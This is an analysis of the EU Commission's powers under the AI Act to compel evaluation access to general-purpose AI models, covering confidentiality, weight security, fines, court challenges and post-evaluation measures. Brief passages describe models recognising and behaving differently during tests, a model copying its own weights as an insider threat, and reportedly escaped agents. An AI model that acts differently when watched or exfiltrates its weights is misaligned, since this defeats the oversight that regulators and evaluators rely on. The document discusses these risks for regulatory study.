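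The Commission needs realistic tests and deep access to the model, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. It could use *EvalDetectBench* to find out which of its tests are easiest to recognise, and rewrite those. With access to the model's internals, it could also try a method from Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method may work less well on a model that learned to behave differently without being deliberately trained to.

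An isolated copy of a model may be more likely to detect that it is being tested, because it may find no internet connection, an empty mailbox and a company with no customers. The Commission may therefore have to choose between a secure test and a convincing one, or spend more on simulating a realistic environment.

### The duties that protect a provider's secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It expressly protects intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data as soon as they no longer need it. According to Recital 167, confidentiality should support "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

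Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also imposes a duty of professional secrecy, which forbids EU officials to disclose confidential information, particularly about businesses, even after they leave their posts. Outside experts are not officials, so Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation requires them to comply with the same rule. A researcher who evaluates a model could not describe its architecture to a later employer.

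Before appointing an expert, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has information security protocols or access to them. The expert must then maintain appropriate protocols throughout the appointment. CCIA Europe had wanted adequate protocols to be a strict condition of appointment, and had wanted experts to be required to delete data when their contracts end. The final text does not make protocols a strict condition, but it applies Article 78's rules on cybersecurity and data deletion to experts.

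CCIA Europe had criticised the possibility of using the same expert for competing providers, but the Commission did not ban it. An expert who examines OpenAI's model and then Anthropic's will remember how OpenAI solved a problem. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can pass on such knowledge unintentionally. But a ban would make evaluations harder, because few people can do this work and an expert who has seen several models can judge each of them better. The Commission could reduce the risk by showing experts only what they need for their part of the evaluation.

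A provider might also worry about its information reaching other governments. Article 78(5) allows the Commission to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The UK's AI Security Institute would be an obvious partner, but it may not count as a regulator because it has no rules to enforce.

According to a critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favours companies because authorities may disclose only what is "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by calling something confidential. The first claim seems to misread the article, which applies those words to the data that authorities request. The second is a weak objection to Article 92, under which the Commission may demand even source code. A provider cannot refuse access on the ground that the code is secret, because Article 78 sets out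 how authorities must treat the secrets they see. The critique is stronger on disclosure to the public.

### Copies of the weights

Most leaked business information loses value over time, but a stolen copy of a model's weights stays useful. The thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. The provider could try to claim damages from the EU, but compensation would not prevent the copy from being misused.

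BSA cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to steal model weights from a developer. BSA called the weights of leading models high-value targets for states and organised crime, and argued that a duty to hand them over contradicts the strict custody that regulators otherwise demand. The Code supports this point, because its signatories must list every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt them, raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and restrict physical access to the data centre. If the AI Office received a copy, the provider would have to rely on the Office to apply most of these protections to it.

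The danger of theft also depends on how capable the model is. The Code exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one. Stealing an exempt model would still hurt its owner, but it would add little to what criminals can do. The Commission has the most reason to be careful with the most capable unreleased models.

If the testers work on the provider's premises, there is no extra copy of the weights to steal. Charnock and colleagues list other safeguards, such as escorts, background checks, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically, from industries where outsiders regularly review secrets. The provider can also limit how fast data leaves the room. Suppose the weights are one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries 10 kilobytes a second. The text from 100 million tokens of testing, about 400 megabytes, would take around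 11 hours to leave, whereas the weights would take more than three years.

These measures would not protect everything. A tester can remember how a model works, and even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. Testing on the provider's premises also weakens the Commission's secrecy, since the provider controls the building and the machines. The provider could learn a good deal from who visits, how long they stay and what equipment they ask for.

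A secure facility run by a third party might therefore be the better choice when the Commission distrusts the provider. It would need hardware that can run the model and security at least as good as the provider's. It would also have to prevent the model from copying its own weights out of storage, since the Code counts a model that does this as an insider threat. Few buildings in Europe are likely to meet all these conditions, and one that held several companies' models would be an especially attractive target.

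In most cases, the best solution is probably to leave the weights on the provider's hardware, disable logging of prompts and replies, and give the Commission's testers access through a controlled connection.

### Access to the Commission's file

If an evaluation contributes to a case that may end in a fine, the provider must be able to see the evidence against it. It can ask for access to the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional case.

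Under Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation, the provider receives every document mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the whole file without redactions. They may not be employees of the provider, which must give the Commission their names in advance. They may use the documents only for that case or related ones under the Act, and may not share them with the provider. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, both that person and the provider must tell the Commission. The Commission can require them to read the most sensitive documents at its offices.

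These limits exist mainly to protect other companies, since a provider already knows its own secrets. Suppose the Commission accuses one provider partly because a rival's model resisted an attack that the provider's model did not. The provider needs to challenge the comparison, but the rival wants to keep the workings of its safeguards secret. The outside experts can read the full results and argue about the method without revealing those workings to the provider. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from the experts if the likely harm from disclosing it outweighs its importance for the defence.

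A company that supplies documents can claim that parts are confidential, but the Commission may require it to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the document as containing nothing confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission may then order disclosure, to take place at least a week later. CCIA Europe considered the one-week period for objections too short when many documents are in dispute, but it remained in the final text.

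The Commission may also want to keep its test questions secret so that it can reuse them. Article 8 excludes the Commission's own confidential information and internal documents from the file, and that exclusion might cover the questions. But a provider accused on the basis of a failed test cannot defend itself properly without knowing the questions. Showing them only to the outside experts would be a reasonable compromise. Those experts would also need the Commission's log, particularly if the Commission had ordered the provider to stop keeping one.

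All these rules apply only if the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. If it does not, neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation requires it to tell the provider the results of an evaluation. The provider could rely on the general right to see one's own file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though that right is also limited by legitimate confidentiality. The Commission would still have good reason to share the results, since the provider is best placed to fix a dangerous weakness.

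### Whether the public learns the results

No rule requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings or even disclose that one took place. Uuk pointed out this gap in the March draft, and the final text does not fill it. The public can request documents under the EU's general access-to-documents law, but that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, which apply unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

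The Commission may still publish its evaluation results, since a summary can leave out the confidential information that Article 78 protects. The article also preserves the Commission's ability to issue warnings. Whether the public hears anything will therefore depend largely on what the Commission chooses to release.

Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a redacted summary after every evaluation. Without one, he argued, journalists, civil society groups and the European Parliament could not judge how well the Commission was using its powers. Firms that build on a model also have a practical interest in the findings. The Actuarial Association of Europe notes that insurers and pension providers remain fully responsible for their decisions when they use these models. An insurer that relies on a model would therefore want to know if the Commission had found a serious fault in it.

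Without the Commission's findings, the public depends mostly on providers' own accounts. The Code's signatories publish summaries of their risk assessments where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material. Outside evaluators who test released models under the Code can normally publish their findings within 30 business days of informing the provider. If the same evaluators worked as the Commission's independent experts, professional secrecy would prevent them from publishing confidential results on their own, so the public could learn less from this more powerful form of testing.

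There are good arguments against publishing too much. A report that a model's filters fail against a certain kind of attack would help attackers until the provider fixed them, and details of a test would let other providers prepare for it. A bad result does not prove that a provider broke the law, but customers and investors may assume it does before the provider has had a chance to respond. If the Commission announced that it had found no dangerous capabilities in three weeks of testing, the provider might misleadingly advertise this as official approval.

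Most of these problems concern the timing and detail of publication. The AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gave the success rate and stated that the safeguards were off, without giving readers a method of attack. The Commission could publish a similar summary once the provider had commented and fixed any urgent weakness. A useful summary would identify the model version, the risk, the kind of access, the length of the tests and any sign that the model recognised it was being tested. If a weakness could not be fixed quickly, the Commission could first warn the firms that use the model and publish the details later.

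## How access is compelled and what an evaluation can lead to

Suppose a fictional company, Tarnbridge, sells a model classified as posing systemic risk. The company is based in California, has an office in Dublin, and had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year. European customers report that the model helped someone map a water company's control systems, although Tarnbridge's own reports rate this ability as weak. The Commission consults the Board and decides to evaluate the model.

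### The access decision

The Commission would send Tarnbridge an access decision, a formal act that obliges the company to open the model to testers. It must contain the elements that the European Commission's official text of Article 92 lists, along with the technical details that the Implementing Regulation requires, and might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(1)(b) and 92(3) |
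| Purpose | To find out whether the model can attack industrial control systems |
| Reasons | Customers' reports contradict the company's tests, and filters on the public API hide the model's underlying ability |
| Means and components | An API to the version on sale, with and without filters, that also lets testers train the model further |
| Minimum capacity | 100,000 tokens a minute |
| Time limit | 14 days |
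| Possible fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The row with the reasons matters most if the case goes to court, because the EU courts can annul a decision whose reasons are inadequate.

### Deadlines and who answers for the company

The Implementing Regulation sets no minimum period for giving access. The Commission sets the period in each case and must take account of the company's interests and the needs of the investigation. The period starts on the working day after the company receives the decision. If Tarnbridge receives it on Monday 1 March 2027, the 14 days run from 2 March to the end of 15 March. The company must also act "without undue delay", so it should not wait until the 15th if the accounts are ready on the 5th.

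Tarnbridge can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Under the European Commission's regulation, officials then assess whether the request is well substantiated and whether a delay would harm the investigation. Tarnbridge would have a good case if it had never offered outsiders a way to train this model and needed another week to build one. Its case would be stronger if it opened the ordinary API on time and asked for the extra week only for the training tool.

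The people who legally represent the company, usually its directors, must provide the access. Article 91 lets authorised lawyers answer a request for information on a client's behalf, but Article 92 has no such provision for access. Tarnbridge's outside lawyers can still argue with the Commission about the decision, and its engineers will set up the accounts, but the directors are responsible for making sure that access is provided. Any fine would fall on the company, because Article 101 allows fines only on providers.

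### Challenging the decision in court

A company can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, but only if the decision has binding legal effects. In *IBM* (1981), the Court of Justice refused for this reason to hear a challenge to a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its provisional case against a company under competition law.

An email asking whether Tarnbridge would let a few officials try the model is not binding. The company could decline without risking the fine for refusing access, though the Commission might remind it of its general duty to cooperate. Tarnbridge also could not challenge the email in court. The access decision, by contrast, creates a duty that the Commission can enforce with a fine, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

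Tarnbridge would have two months and ten days to sue, until 11 May. Suing would not suspend the decision, so the company would have to give access on 15 March, risk a fine, or ask the President of the General Court for a suspension. It would need a plausible case and would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. It would struggle to show this for a few weeks of API access. Such harm would be easier to show if the Commission demanded a copy of the weights, because a leak could not be undone.

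If Tarnbridge gave access and later won its case, the Commission would normally be unable to use the test results against it.

### The fine for refusing access

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

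Tarnbridge's maximum fine is €600 million, which is 3% of its €20 billion turnover. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the maximum is instead €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level, the €15 million maximum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is, although any fine must still be proportionate.

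Article 101 refers to the turnover of providers and does not mention corporate groups. If the provider were a small subsidiary of a large company, the Commission would probably want to count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases. The company could argue that the wording does not allow this.

The maximum fine is the same whether a provider gives access a day late or refuses it for a year. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. A provider would probably not be negligent if a power failure delayed the tests. Providing an API so slow that the testers could not finish might well count as a failure to give access, because the Implementing Regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

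Paying the fine would not give the Commission access to the model. Under other EU laws, the Commission can press a company to comply through periodic penalty payments, which grow for each day that it does not. Article 101 mentions such payments once, in a sentence on how to fix their amount, and the Implementing Regulation refers to them in its rules on time limits. In his comments on the draft, Uuk pointed out that neither text sets the grounds for imposing them, the procedure or the maximum, whereas the DSA and DMA do. He asked the Commission to fill the gap.

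The final regulation does not fill the gap, and probably could not have, because an implementing act cannot add a new penalty to the law. A provider could reasonably object to any daily penalty over access to a model.

The Commission can impose such penalties in cases about AI systems, where the limit is 5% of average daily turnover. For a company of Tarnbridge's size, that would be about €2.7 million a day, which would reach €600 million after 219 days. In a case about a model, the Commission would have to fine Tarnbridge once, adopt a new access decision, and start again if the company still refused. A company could therefore refuse access for a long time if it feared the test results more than losing 3% of its turnover.

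### The provider's defence

Before imposing the fine, the Commission would have to open proceedings and send Tarnbridge its preliminary findings. The company would then have at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its reply may not exceed 50 pages, apart from annexes that only supply evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) called for at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases, and the possibility of a longer reply. The final text includes none of this, although Tarnbridge could ask for an extension under the general rule. Three weeks should be enough in a dispute over refused access, where the main facts are what the Commission requested and what the company supplied, but it is short for a case built on months of testing, especially because the company sees the Commission's file only after it receives the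 findings.

Article 94 gives Tarnbridge further rights by applying Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the law on market surveillance. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before acting. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

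Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order", so Tarnbridge could argue that it had a right to be heard before the access decision too. The Commission could reply that the borrowed rights apply only with the necessary changes, and that an early warning would give a provider time to alter the model. It could also point out that Article 92 makes the structured dialogue optional, which would be odd if a hearing always had to come first. In the Act's recitals, the European Union (2024) describes the borrowed rights as a safeguard "where needed" beyond the Act's own procedural rights, and both sides could rely on those words. Unless the matter is urgent, the Commission would be wise to allow the ten working days, since a two-week delay would do less harm than losing the case for lack of a hearing.

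If the Commission fined Tarnbridge, the company could go to court again. The judges could annul the access decision but not rewrite it, whereas they could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Tarnbridge might therefore challenge a fine of €200 million and end up with a larger one, though increases are rare.

### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

The Commission has five years from the day of the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start only when it ends, so a provider cannot escape a fine by refusing access for long enough.

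The period matters more for a single act, such as a misleading answer to a request for information. Suppose Tarnbridge gave one on 1 June 2027. The Commission could impose a fine until 1 June 2032. If it requested access to the model on 1 June 2031 to check the answer, a new five-year period would run until 1 June 2036. Requests for information, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings also restart the period. However often the Commission restarts it, the Commission must impose the fine within ten years of the infringement, or by 1 June 2037 in this example. Only the time a Commission decision spends before the EU courts extends that limit.

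CCIA Europe wanted such steps to pause the period instead of restarting it. It also wanted a closed list of steps, but the final text covers "any action" the Commission takes for its investigation. Uuk thought the five-year period was appropriate and in line with the DSA, DMA and competition law. The Commission plans similar rules for AI systems. Its October draft lists six steps that would each restart a five-year period, again with a ten-year limit, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

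An access request may not restart the limitation period for every possible infringement. It does so only if the Commission makes the request to investigate conduct that can lead to a fine. If the Commission requested access only to study a systemic risk and did not suspect a breach, Tarnbridge could argue that the request did not restart the period for an older, unrelated infringement.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and attempts to enforce payment restart that period too.

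### A provider with no EU office

If Tarnbridge closed its Dublin office but kept selling the model in Europe, its duties would stay the same, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms.

Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they sell a model there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative, reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed one. The Commission can send the representative an access decision, and Article 92 names the representative alongside the provider as someone who must respond. But the representative may be a small office that keeps a copy of the documentation and cannot provide access to the model.

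Collecting a fine would also be harder. The member states must enforce the Commission's fines, but only against what the company owns in the EU, such as a bank account or money that European customers owe it. Courts outside the EU generally do not collect a foreign authority's fines, so the Commission could not count on a court in California to do so.

The Commission can order a provider to stop supplying a model in the EU, which gives it more influence over a company that wants to keep its European customers. It has the least influence over a developer that has no business in Europe and has published its model's weights for anyone to download. The published weights already give the Commission most of the access it needs to evaluate the model, but it can do little to make the developer act on the results.

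### A provider that withdraws the model

Tarnbridge might respond to the access decision by withdrawing the model from the European market on 10 March, five days before the deadline. The decision would still bind the company, because a withdrawn model still counts as placed on the market. But this evaluation concerns systemic risk, so if no customer had kept a copy, Tarnbridge could fairly ask the Commission to drop the evaluation.

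If Tarnbridge deleted the weights after receiving the decision, it would make access impossible and could hardly deny doing so intentionally. The Commission would find it harder to punish a deletion before the decision, since Article 92 does not expressly allow it to order a company to preserve a model.

Withdrawal would remove the immediate danger, but European customers would lose the product and the Commission would not find out why Tarnbridge's tests had missed the problem. If the company soon returned to the market with a version from the same pre-training run, the Commission could continue its evaluation.

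### Negotiated access to Mythos 5

EU officials have so far obtained access to leading models by asking for it. The best-known case is Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic has supplied only to approved partners since June 2026. On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to the model and was testing it. This was three months after the partners received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

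Accounts of the delay differ because they count from different points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, so they began around April, before Mythos 5 was available outside the company, and presumably concerned an earlier model at first. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA received access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, and that the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1.

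Nothing public suggests that Article 92 played a part in ENISA's access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier attributed the access to "our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. For most of the negotiations, the Commission could not have compelled access, because its power to do so began only on 2 August. That power belongs to the Commission, not ENISA, and nobody has reported that the Commission appointed the agency to evaluate the model on its behalf.

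The new power may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic knew during the last five weeks of the talks that the Commission could demand access to models on the EU market, which gave it a reason to settle the matter amicably. No published account confirms that this influenced the company, and it made its promise before the power applied.

The Commission might not have been able to use Article 92 even in August, because it would have had to show that Mythos 5 was on the EU market, for example through an approved partner in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, and that the United States had restricted Mythos 5 in June. If such a restriction forbade a company to share a model abroad, the company would have to break either American or EU law, and the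 Commission would have to decide whether to fine it for refusing to share the model.

When the Commission negotiates, it can ask for a model that is not yet on the market, does not have to consult the Board, and avoids a lawsuit. But the company can decide which version to share, on what terms and for how long. The company can also take months, as Anthropic did, whereas Tarnbridge had 14 days.

Voluntary tests also do not count as the Article 92 evaluation that must take place before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than expected, its results could justify opening such an evaluation, but the Commission would probably have to repeat the important tests before it could order Anthropic to add safeguards.

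### Measures after an evaluation

The Commission can stop if it finds nothing wrong in an evaluation. If it finds a problem, it has several options under Article 93 of the Act.

| Measure | Condition in Article 93 |
|---|---|
| Order the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate |
| Order it to reduce a systemic risk | The same, and an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
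| Order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate |
| Make the provider's own commitments binding | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them in a structured dialogue |

The option to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the authorised representative, but not Article 55, which contains the duties to test models with systemic risk and keep them secure. If Tarnbridge had tested its model badly, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would have to use one of the other options to make the company change the model.

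It is also strange that an order to add a filter requires an evaluation but an order to recall the whole model does not. Lawmakers may have wanted to let the Commission remove a model quickly. They can hardly have meant recall to be the easier choice, and the principle of proportionality would normally prevent the Commission from recalling a model that a filter could make safe.

A restriction might limit a model to vetted customers or disable its ability to run programs. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also covers copies that customers already have. Withdrawal and recall have almost the same effect on a model that customers use only through an API, because the provider can switch off the service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

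On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's escaped agents, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks this is the first time the Commission has publicly mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents, though he considers a recall unlikely. The Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93 by early December.

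A provider that ignores one of these orders faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses access. The Commission depends on the provider to carry out the order, since Article 93 does not let officials switch off a model themselves or instruct a cloud company to do it.

Suppose Tarnbridge gives access, and the testers find that the model takes over a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts without filters and in 4 of 20 with them. The filters appear to do little, and the Commission now has a serious and substantiated concern. In a structured dialogue, the company offers to limit the model's hacking tools to verified security firms, improve its filters within 30 days and pay for new tests. The Commission can make these promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

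This would suit both sides if the promises were precise enough to check. It would spare Tarnbridge a public order and the Commission a court case. If Trnbridge later stopped running the new tests, the Commission could open proceedings or reopen closed ones. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the company for the broken promise alone. Article 101 allows fines for failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and Tarnbridge would argue that it had offered the measure and the Commission had not requested it. The Commission could reply that its decision made the offer binding.

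CCIA Europe objected that the power to reopen closed cases leaves companies permanently uncertain. The regulation gives ineffective measures, misleading information and a significant change in the model's risks as examples of when the Commission may do so. But it introduces them with "including", so other grounds are possible.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings and without evaluating the model first. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, at first sight, that somebody has infringed the Act.

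The Act never mentions interim measures against models. CCIA Europe concluded that the Commission had exceeded its powers and asked it to delete the paragraph, or at least to guarantee providers a hearing and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk strongly supported the paragraph, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the firms that build on it and their users. He wanted the power to continue after proceedings open, and he asked for an explicit statement that it covers models already on sale. The Commission kept the paragraph and adopted none of these changes.

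The regulation cites two articles of the Act as its legal basis: Article 92(6), on arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), on arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither appears to include a power to ban a product, even temporarily.

The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the law at the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that without them, the Commission's final decision might be ineffective. In *Ford* (1984), however, the Court annulled an interim measure that went beyond what the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 end in a fine, so a temporary ban on a model would go beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision.

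Article 93 is a better basis for a temporary ban. It lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate, and a temporary ban would be a milder form of such an order. The hearing that CCIA Europe wanted would then follow from Article 94, which requires the Commission to hear the provider beforehand or, in urgent cases, as soon as possible afterwards.

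On this reading, Article 5(3) adds little to the Commission's other powers and is narrower in one respect. If Tarnbridge's model suddenly proved able to shut down water plants but the company had followed every rule, the Commission could not order interim measures, because there would be no infringement. It could still use Article 93 to order the company to restrict the model.
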